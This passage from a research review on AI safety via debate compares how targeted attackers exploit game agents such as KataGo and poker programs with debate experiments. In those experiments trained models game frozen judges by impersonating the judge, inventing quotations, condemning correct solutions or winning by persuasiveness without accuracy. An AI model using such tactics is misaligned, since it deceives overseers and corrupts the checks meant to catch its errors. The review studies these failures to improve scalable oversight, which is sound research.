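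The gaps between the debaters seem to have been different again with human judges. The average ratings from the model judges were 141 for GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, 79 for Claude 2.1 with best-of-4, and −60 for GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. Human accuracy was clearly higher with GPT-4-Turbo and very similar with the other two, even though Claude's rating was closer to GPT-4-Turbo's than to GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and language models differ in what persuades them. Some of the discrepancy may have arisen because the lower-rated debaters argued over a different set of questions, since people can't judge the same story twice.

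The best evidence that training can produce persuasiveness that carries over to another judge comes from Arnesen and colleagues, who compared their training judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, with GPT-4o. Win rates under the two judges correlated almost perfectly for debaters but only moderately for consultants. Apparently, the consultants had learned to persuade mainly the judge they trained against, while the debaters had learned something that both judges rewarded.

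This makes it less likely that the debaters were winning through quirks of a single judge, but the two judges could share flaws, since both are OpenAI models of the same generation. The correlation also measures only whether the win rates rise and fall together across a handful of checkpoints from one training run. It provides no evidence about weaknesses specific to one debater. For example, if P withdraws fair quotations whenever someone objects to them, it will probably lose under either judge, but no checkpoint in the comparison was trying to exploit that weakness.

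More recent experiments suggest that whether debate helps at all can depend on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges answered a question before and after reading a debate about it, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while consultancy brought no improvement.

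Among model judges without an assigned starting belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.068$). The debaters were the same for both judges, so differences in the debaters' persuasiveness can't explain why one judge improved and the other apparently got worse.

Weak judges may also have trouble with adversarial argument itself. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and present the outcome to the judge. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative procedure, whereas two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% better with debate. A trend measured with a strong judge may therefore not hold when the judge is much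 weaker than the debaters, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to address.

### The researchers' own caveats

Khan and colleagues describe the link between rating and accuracy as only "weak evidence" that debate produces truthful information under optimal play, and they concluded from their error analysis that their debaters were far from optimal. They also note that the judges could rely on verified quotations. Without these, a debater could invent an alternative story, and a judge who hadn't read the original would have no way to find out.

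Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger models might discover strategies that confuse the judge, such as obfuscated arguments, and that access to a text the judge cannot see may be a poor model of superior reasoning. Kenton and colleagues raise the reservation most relevant to exploitability, which is that what matters is the safety of the "optima/equilibria" that training in the debate game produces. They only prompted their own debaters and did not train them. Testing whether a debater has reached an equilibrium requires an opponent that tries to beat it.

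In 2023, Radhakrishnan proposed testing whether debate still works under the assumption that the models are already scheming against their overseers. The three studies from 2024 did not include such a test. A simple version would compare the judge's accuracy when a targeted attacker defends the wrong answer with its accuracy in self-play debates.

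## Games in which ratings and exploitability were both measured

Researchers who build game-playing programs have often tested the same agent against both ordinary opponents and an opponent chosen or trained to beat it. In most of the cases below, results against ordinary opponents poorly predicted how badly the agent could lose. A few agents did much better against opponents meant to beat them, though it is sometimes unclear whether the agent was strong or the attack was weak.

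### Small games with an exact answer

Leduc poker is a miniature poker game with a six-card deck, so a computer can find the exact best response to any strategy. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent on it for 100,000 games with a standard reinforcement-learning method. A near-equilibrium player then won an average of 0.72 units per game against the agent.

The agent's NashConv was 4.78. NashConv covers both seats, so 0.72 should be compared with half of that, 2.39 units per game. The strong opponent therefore won only about 30% of the most it could have won. An agent that plays at random has a NashConv of 4.74, so the trained agent's worst case was no better than that of random play.

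Liar's Dice, a bluffing game about hidden dice, is a milder case. The near-equilibrium player won 0.655 units per game from an agent with a NashConv of 1.58. The most an opponent could win from that agent on average is half its NashConv, or 0.79 units per game, so the near-equilibrium player won about 83% of the maximum (Timbers and colleagues give 87%).

A near-equilibrium player, like the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors, doesn't adjust to its opponent's mistakes. It can win almost as much as a best responder would, or far less, and the match result alone doesn't show which.

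### Poker programs that did worse than folding

Full-size poker is too large to compute an exact best response. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) uses a substitute that takes less computation, called local best response. It uses the target's betting probabilities to calculate which cards the target is likely to hold, then makes the bet with the highest expected payoff, assuming nobody will bet again.

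Local best response was tested against Slumbot and Act1, the programs that came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. In these units, the winning margin in every match among the top three programs was below 24. Local best response won about 4,020 from Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1, more than four times the 750 that each would have lost by folding every hand.

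The competition ranking did not predict these losses either. Slumbot beat Act1 head-to-head but lost more to the attack than Act1 did. Both figures are lower bounds on exploitability, so they don't prove that Slumbot is more exploitable than Act1. Lisý and Bowling could not test the competition's winner in time, but they expected it to be highly exploitable as well.

### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search, whose size is measured in visits per move. The researchers estimated its rating at 512 visits per move as about 4,500, on a scale where the world's top-ranked player was rated 3,845.

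The researchers kept KataGo's weights fixed and trained an attacker from random initial weights. An untrained attacker would almost never beat KataGo at full strength and would learn little from playing it, so they started with early, weak versions of the program. Whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, initially 50%, they moved it to a stronger version or allowed KataGo more search. The attacker could query KataGo's network while planning its moves, but could not see the weights.

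The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. When the researchers added a rule against such passes, the attacker lost every game, so they trained a second attacker against the modified program. The second attacker won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo without search, and 973 of 1,000 against the original program at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

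The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. That estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

The same attacker plays poorly against ordinary players. A Go novice on the research team beat it, and in more than 2,300 public games on an online server it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It planned its moves as if its opponents would play like KataGo, which may have lost it some games against people, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. If KataGo were its only opponent, a 97.3% win rate would put its Elo rating more than 600 points above KataGo's. In a pool that also included amateur players, its losses to them would lower its rating, as losses did for debater X in the earlier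 example.

When Wang and colleagues ran the attacker unchanged against two other superhuman programs, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Yet a Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it by hand to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, and other people have since beaten several more programs with it. A trained attacker can therefore transfer badly even when many agents share the weakness it exploits. Tests that run an attacker on other debaters could likewise make a common weakness look specific to one of them.

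### How later defences held

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions typical of the ring attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later KataGo networks and tried two other defences. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 network. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design suited to local patterns, with a vision transformer. The table gives the strongest attackers' win rates at high search, and the compute used to train each attacker as a share of the compute used to train its target.

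| Target | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
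| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is misleadingly high because Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer program only briefly, and because the attacker's total includes 2,223 GPU-days already spent on the original attack. Training the attacker further took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the program.

All the attackers in the table used some version of the ring attack. The defences made it less reliable, but it still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network when KataGo used 65,536 visits. That is about a thousand times the search that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play. They also found an unrelated exploit, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

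In one comparison, cross-play favoured the program that was easier to exploit. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 KataGo won 66% of its games against the program that had been through nine rounds of attack and defence. But the 2022 version lost 97% of its games to an attacker trained with 10% as much compute as it was, while the defended program lost 59% to an attacker trained with 26% as much compute as it was.

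### Top-rated Pokémon players

*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to a debate tournament followed by targeted attacks. It compared 11 agents that play competitive Pokémon, a two-player battle game with hidden information and simultaneous moves. The agents included simple rule-based players, a language model, a model trained to imitate human games, and several agents trained by reinforcement learning. The benchmark had four tournaments, for agents trained with 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams of Pokémon, and every pair played 100 games.

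The researchers then froze the agent with the highest Elo rating in each tournament and trained an attacker against it, starting from the imitation model. After 3 million training steps, all four attackers won about 100% of their games.

In the three-team tournament, the top-rated agent beat all ten others, winning at least 59 of 100 games against each. Those results are consistent with an exploitability of zero, but the attack suggests a figure close to the maximum of 0.5. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers define exploitability by the worst pairing of teams but drew teams at random in the tournament.

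That complication doesn't arise with a single team, where the top-rated agent won 76% of its games on average, including 96 of 100 against the imitation model. After further training as an attacker, the imitation model almost always beat the top-rated agent. In this case, there was already some sign of weakness in the tournament, where another agent beat the top-rated one in 83 of 100 games.

Like the attackers, the four top-rated agents had started from the imitation model. An attacker can therefore find weaknesses in an agent that started from the same model, but the target may have other weaknesses that neither agent found.

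Angliss and colleagues also had people play the top-rated one-team agent. It won some games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players learned to beat it after enough games in a row. Testing it in only a few games against an expert would have made it look much less exploitable than it was.

### When an attack fails

The best evidence that self-play can make an agent harder to exploit comes from Solly, the Liar's Poker agent. As described earlier, attackers in the three-player game won far less from its later versions than from a very early one. In the two-player game, Dewey and colleagues report that Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands against a trained attacker and 48% of 100 hands against elite human players. With so few hands against people, the difference between the two rates is not statistically significant, so the attacker may have done no better than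 the human players.

There are good reasons to think Solly was hard to exploit. Its attackers kept winning a little, so they had something to learn from, and its training method has strong guarantees of converging to equilibrium in two-player games. But those guarantees don't cover the three-player game. The attackers also trained for only a million steps, whereas Solly had played billions of hands. And the game was tiny, with three digits per player, each between 1 and 3.

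The failed attack on Timbers and colleagues' chess program is much weaker evidence, because the attacker probably never found a first win to learn from. It beat the version saved after 50,000 training updates, but no version saved after 100,000 or more. The attacker wasn't very good at chess, since it drew about 10% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. It also started from random weights, without the graded series of weaker opponents that Wang and colleagues used or the imitation model that Angliss and colleagues used. Timbers and colleagues suggest trying a better starting point.

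Compute may also have mattered. The large-game experiments of Timbers and colleagues each used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day, while the ring attack took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single Nvidia V100 GPU. The chips aren't directly comparable, but the ring attack clearly used far more compute. An attack doesn't always need that much, since the passing attack took only about 20 GPU-days, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute.

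In poker, a failed attack can conceal a large weakness. Lisý and Bowling tested a program that used full information about the cards but considered only a few bet sizes. When they limited their attack, local best response, to the same sizes, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand. When they allowed it 56 betting options in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 thousandths per hand against the same program, because it could now try bets that the program handled badly.

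Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, tested a later poker program, DeepStack, against local best response. They gave the attack several sets of bets to choose from, and it still lost by more than 350 thousandths of a big blind per game. They conclude that either the attack needed to look further ahead or DeepStack was substantially less exploitable than earlier programs. They also prove that their method approaches an equilibrium if it has accurate value estimates and enough computation. But DeepStack considers only a few bets so that it can play at normal speed, and they acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover this shortcut. There is good evidence that DeepStack improved on the competition programs, but it doesn't establish how exploitable DeepStack was.

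An attacker's progress can stall even in a long training run. Tseng and colleagues tested attackers against a program that had been through nine rounds of defence. One attacker won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096, and its progress at that higher setting stopped after 1,401 GPU-days. A different attacker, trained for 7,337 GPU-days, won 59% at 4,096 visits. If the researchers had trained only the first attacker, they might have concluded that extra search fixed the program's weakness. Similarly, three intermediate versions of the defended program seemed robust until a later attacker beat them all.

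### How far the comparison with debate holds

These results are a good reason not to assume that a highly rated debater is hard to exploit. However, they can't be used to reliably predict how often an attacker would beat a debater, because debate differs from these games in ways that could help either the attacker or the debater.

Debate has too many strategies for training to cover more than a fraction of them, but a large space doesn't by itself make an agent exploitable. If a debater had only 20 sensible choices for each word, a 150-word speech could take about 10<sup>195</sup> forms, compared with the roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible states that Wang and colleagues give for Go. Many of those speeches would make the same argument, so the number of distinct strategies is much smaller than 10<sup>195</sup>. No-limit poker also has a large space, with more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision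 points, and DeepStack withstood an attack that beat its predecessors.

Self-play is a closer parallel to debate. After the transformer program also proved vulnerable, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining cause of the ring weakness. They suggest that an agent may explore too little if its only opponent has the same strength and reasoning. A debater trained only against copies of itself would have the same kind of gap in its training if those copies never challenged a quotation.

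KataGo learned from scratch, whereas a language model is trained on many human arguments before it starts to debate, so it may be able to answer objections that never came up in self-play. The Pokémon results suggest that training on human data gives only limited protection, because the top-rated agents had learned from human games first and still lost almost every game to their attackers. However, a general language model's training data is much more varied than a record of Pokémon battles.

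A finished debater is a fixed target, as KataGo was, so anyone who can run a copy can practise against it as often as they like. Attackers of a commercial model may see only its text, however, whereas Wang and colleagues' attacker also had access to its target's internal predictions. During debate training both sides change, so a weakness that the opponent finds may soon disappear. The Go experiments are only partly reassuring. KataGo quickly learned to beat a particular attacker, but further training usually produced another attacker that could beat it. Across the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

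The comparison between Go and debate is weakest in how the winner is decided. Go has exact scoring rules, whereas a judge who can be inconsistent or wrong decides a debate. An erratic judge may prevent any attacker from winning 97% of debates, and would make the attacker's training signal noisier. A judge may also forgive a single bad answer, while a Go player who loses a large group of stones usually can't recover. But a debate attacker can also win by exploiting the judge.

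Games also have this problem to some extent. The passing attack on KataGo relied on a computer Go scoring rule that gives a player no credit for territory with enemy stones still in it, even if those stones could not survive. In Timbers and colleagues' attack on a different Go program, human players would have removed the doomed stones and counted the game as a win for the target. Both attacks resemble a judge exploit because the attacker won under the official procedure in a way that human players might not accept as a real win.

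A debater defending the correct answer might also have an advantage that no Go player has, because it may have better evidence available and a lie may be easier to refute than to defend. If so, this could limit an attacker's win rate when it argues for a wrong answer. The attacker could still do very well in the half of its debates where it defends the correct one.

A large advantage also doesn't help a player who doesn't know how to use it. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones until move 189 and won by a huge margin, using moves that a beginner might have found. Their Go expert also beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. A debater defending a true claim could lose similarly if an attacker persuaded it to withdraw the quotation that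 proved its case.

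## Exploits that appeared when debate players were optimised against a judge

In the Go and Pokémon experiments, researchers froze one player and trained another to beat it. In the debate experiments of 2026, researchers instead froze the judge, then trained the debaters or searched for the arguments the judge favoured most. The debaters often found ways to win without arguing better. Most of these methods exploited flaws in the judge, so we learn little from them about how well a particular debater would withstand an attack.

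### Training against a judge without a critic

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes the simplest case, which involves no debate. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems. A model wrote several answers to each problem, judged them without seeing the correct answer, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou calls this self-play, although the model has no opponent. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%.

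Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer with little reasoning. A judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so the overstatement must be small when a model is usually right. When the models could reason at length, the gap between the pass rate and true accuracy was about 9 to 13 percentage points, compared with 74 in the main experiment.

The wrong answers also fooled judges that took no part in the training. A Llama model accepted 57% of them, up from 48% before training, and a Gemma model accepted 92%, up from 76%. Requiring three judges from different model families to agree still let 55% through. The judge accepted only about 1% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer first, compared with 72% when Zhou merely told it to recompute the solution. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem, which scalable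 oversight cannot assume.

A follow-up study, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), trained two small models against frozen judges in 12 pairings. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where it was recorded, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. The table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter model with three judges from the Qwen2.5 family, before training and after 150 steps.

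| Judge's size | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The larger judges were harder to fool, but the largest still accepted a solution from the other trained model that was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. The judges may not be the only reason accuracy failed to improve. When Wang rewarded the 0.5-billion-parameter model for correct answers instead, it still made no clear gain, although the larger model improved by about five points.

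In both studies, a persuasiveness score would have improved steadily. Only checking answers against the key showed that the models were becoming more persuasive without getting better at mathematics. Zhou points out that debate works differently, because a second model could expose the errors.

### Adding a critic

In a 2026 experiment on the effect of a critic, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. When the proposer trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the absent critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

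Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob's critiques, 72.6% without them, and 77.3% in a run that rewarded correct answers directly. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the other two runs. Its accuracy also stayed near the peak as training continued, which matters more in practice than the higher peak because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The size of the gain is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had a higher peak than training without critiques, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

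These results depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that in preliminary runs without a limit, Bob won on almost every problem and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Bob's win rate was a clear warning only because the researchers recorded win rates separately for each role instead of averaging them.

The word limit kept the game balanced but did not make Bob honest. Late in training, he rarely conceded, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. In some critiques he identified steps that Alice had skipped. In others he quibbled over the wording of the problem, or used bold text and capitals to insist that her solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

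The standard measurements showed little sign of this. The judge's verdicts stayed well correlated with the correct answers for much longer than they had without a critic. Kenton and colleagues also ran cross-play between each checkpoint and opponents from slightly earlier or later in training. The win rates became fairly stable after about 40% of training and showed no clear cycles. The researchers found Bob's tactics by reading transcripts.

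Bob's tactics were worse against a weakened judge, which had no hidden reasoning and was limited to replies of fewer than 50 words. He invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. This time the correlation between verdicts and correct answers fell noticeably. Giving Alice a rebuttal brought her accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge, though she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

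Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment in which debate training raised the proposer's accuracy while judge hacking got worse. The proposer and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems were competition questions from the MATH dataset. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first critique and denounce it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

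In the four-turn run with the weaker judge, the share of verdicts that matched the truth fell sharply after about 50 training steps. It fell more slowly when the judge was the same model as the debaters. The published curves come from a single random seed, so they are better evidence that such a decline can happen than of how often it does.

A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse, because training compares several solutions to the same problem. It works as long as correct solutions score higher than wrong ones, even if they don't win outright. Suppose 90% of solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It is right 87% of the time. After the critic becomes harsher, the judge accepts 40% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones, and is right only 45.5% of the time. Training still favours correct solutions, because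 their advantage has only fallen from 50 percentage points to 35.

In the MATH experiment, the exploit was visible in the judge's accuracy but not in the proposer's. The critic's rising win rate was ambiguous because it could have meant that the critic was finding more errors, and ruling this out required knowing that the solutions were improving. On questions without an answer key, researchers could not have measured either the judge's accuracy or the proposer's.

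### Choosing the best of many arguments

Arcadia Alignment studied the same kind of game without training, using the best-of-N method described earlier. Its main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge on 28 questions covering programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, the debater wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500.

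On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made no clear further difference to accuracy on any of the three kinds of task.

Arcadia Alignment treats this result as inconclusive. The questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter, and stronger selection makes the estimates noisier because they rest on fewer critiques. Selection did help on five of the ten programming questions, because the chosen critiques were better at identifying inputs that made the program fail. It reduced accuracy on one question where even the best critiques found no such input.

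In one published example, the winning critique had the right verdict but the wrong details. A program had to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point in a network. A weak critique used a test case of three points in a row, starting from the middle. Its calculation gave 6 steps, which matched the program's formula, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The strong critique gave the true answer as 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other, so both the program and the calculation that persuaded the judge were wrong.

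Because best-of-N only selects among arguments that the model already writes, it can easily miss a rare one. If a line of attack appears in one critique out of 1,000, the chance that a pool of 50 contains it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 4.9\%.$$

An attack that needs three unusual moves in a row, each with a 1% chance, would come up about once in a million attempts. Training can build such an attack in stages. If the first move helps slightly, training makes it more common, which gives the model more chances to try the second.

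The two methods also differ in how far they move a model's output away from its starting point. A standard measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here in units called nats. Choosing the best of $n$ samples moves the output by at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.4 nats for 10 samples and 2.9 for 50. In one of Wang's pairings, the trained model had moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats by the time the judge was accepting 30% of the wrong answers that it would originally have rejected. With a stronger judge, a different model had moved 13.5 to 15.8 nats. Moving 5 nats by selection would take about 400 samples, and moving 13.5 would take about two million. The comparison is rough, since training also changes a model's output in ways that have no effect on the judge.

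When an exploit is common, best-of-N finds it easily. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and selected the ones the judge preferred. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the true pass rate barely changed. Best-of-N can therefore demonstrate a weakness with little effort, but if it finds none, that is poor evidence that a trained attacker would also fail.

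### Manipulative arguments and human judges

People can also be swayed by tactics that have nothing to do with the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated 68 debates about four detective stories. In each, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a manipulative style that relied on early framing, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a culprit.

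The manipulative styles shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish an effect for any one style. The real culprit's accuser used manipulation in half of the manipulated debates and the opponent did in the other half, so the gains and losses in accuracy would largely cancel in an overall average. Judge accuracy would reveal the problem only if researchers reported it separately for the two halves.

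The manipulative side won about 58.6% of the time on average, but this does not establish a lower bound of 0.086 for the ordinary debater's exploitability on these stories. The researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the ordinary debater never had a chance to answer the altered argument. They also kept only manipulated debates that had moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so typical uses of these styles might have less effect.

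An opponent who could respond might do better by pointing out the manipulation. Participants who identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who didn't, although the first group may simply have read more carefully. The experiment also doesn't show that debate training would produce such tactics, because the researchers instructed the models to use them.

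### Why training mostly found flaws in the judge

The judge stays fixed during training, while Alice keeps learning and may soon lose any weakness that Bob finds in her. If harsh language makes the judge more likely to pick Bob, it will still do so thousands of debates later. Training therefore rewards tactics that work on the judge whatever Alice writes, and in this sense it is a targeted attack on the judge.

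Kenton and colleagues found indirect support for this explanation when they trained models on only a fifth of their problems. Skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's errors are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A tactic that exploits these errors on almost any question is also likely to work against almost any opponent.

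The evidence that these were judge exploits comes mainly from transcripts, in which the critics used the same language about very different solutions. None of these experiments reports results for the trained critic against unrelated models, which would be a more direct test. Some of Bob's successes clearly depended on Alice's play, such as when he caught her copying a number incorrectly.

Bob also had disadvantages that a targeted attacker would avoid. Bob shared weights with Alice, and Kenton and colleagues note that the two roles may have interfered with each other's learning. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable. Bob's failure to find a weakness in Alice is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than a separate attacker's failure would be.

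Adding more judges to compensate for flaws in one judge has had mixed results so far. In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues took a weighted vote among several people, and its accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of the procedures they tried with panels of language models significantly improved the panel's accuracy. The debaters were not trained to persuade the panel in either case.

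### Whether a dishonest critic matters

One reply is that a critic's bad behaviour doesn't matter, because developers deploy only the proposer's first answer. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the critic's lies are acceptable as long as the pressure they put on the proposer improves its answers.

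Their experiments provide some support. In one run with the weakened judge, they instructed Bob to mislead it. He kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing him, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary Bob. The MATH experiment had a similar outcome.

But the reply fails once Bob can win regardless of what Alice writes. If the judge rejects 98% of both correct and wrong solutions, Alice's reward no longer depends on whether she is right. This may be why her accuracy collapsed in the runs without a word limit. The limit prevented the collapse, but it could also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error.

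A second difficulty is that Alice and Bob are the same model, so rewarding Bob for bluffing changes the weights that developers later deploy as Alice. Kenton and colleagues worry that a model rewarded for bad behaviour in one setting may behave badly in others, although they raise this about models that cheat on their tasks. They did not measure whether Bob's training made Alice less honest outside debate. Training two separate models would avoid the problem but double the memory required.

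Kenton and colleagues think developers could run full debates after deployment to catch bad behaviour. Bob's honesty would also matter then, because a critic that condemns everything wouldn't help developers tell bad behaviour from good.

An attacker that gets the judge to reject Alice's correct solutions shows that she is exploitable in the debate game, but if developers deploy only the first answer, users still get correct solutions. Wrong answers that survive criticism are a greater danger to users, so an evaluation should also count the wrong solutions that survive the current critic but not a stronger one.

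### Attacks on frozen debaters

As of December 2026, researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they trained an attacker to beat one frozen language-model debater before a judge and reported the attacker's win rate. Buhl and colleagues suggested a version of this experiment in 2025, and *Can we trust the judge?* takes up the idea in a proposal for testing debate with models of human bias.

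Some preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues came close to measuring a critic's exploitability. They trained Alice against a fixed critic, in effect training her to attack the critic and the judge together. The results were no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse. Alice may have learned to get past the fixed critic, but the researchers reported neither her win rate nor her tactics, so the runs don't provide a figure for the critic's exploitability.

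This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that a fixed critic was good enough. Alice may have learned a trick that worked on the fixed critic across all problems, and best-of-N can miss tricks of that kind. This explanation is only plausible, because the experiments also used different models and tasks.

The nearest published targeted attack comes from cooperative debate, in which several models discuss a question and then vote. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker, based on a smaller 4-billion-parameter model, to mislead three copies of Qwen3.5-9B as they discussed multiple-choice questions. Adding the trained attacker to the group reduced the accuracy of the three models' final answers from 68.9% to 25.4%.

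Testing only weaker attackers would have made exploitability look much lower. Five attacks from earlier research left accuracy between 42.8% and 60.1%, and Ju and colleagues' own attacker left it at 61.0% before they trained it for the task. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) studies attackers that only follow a prompt, and such tests could miss much of what a trained attacker would achieve.

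Ju and colleagues then trained the three models to resist the attack, which restored their accuracy to 68.8% with the attacker present. The defence also worked against the strongest of the earlier attacks. But the researchers did not train a new attacker against the defended models. In Go, defences that stopped an existing attacker usually failed against one trained to overcome them.

These figures can't be used to estimate how exploitable a debater would be in AI safety via debate. The models under attack were trying to reach agreement, so they had reason to reconsider when another participant disagreed, whereas a debater who changes sides loses. There was also no judge to persuade, and Ju and colleagues leave settings with a judge to future work. Their result does show that a small attacker can learn to talk larger models out of correct answers. A trained debater that gave way as easily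 would lose many debates it should win, but testing whether it does would require training an attacker against it.
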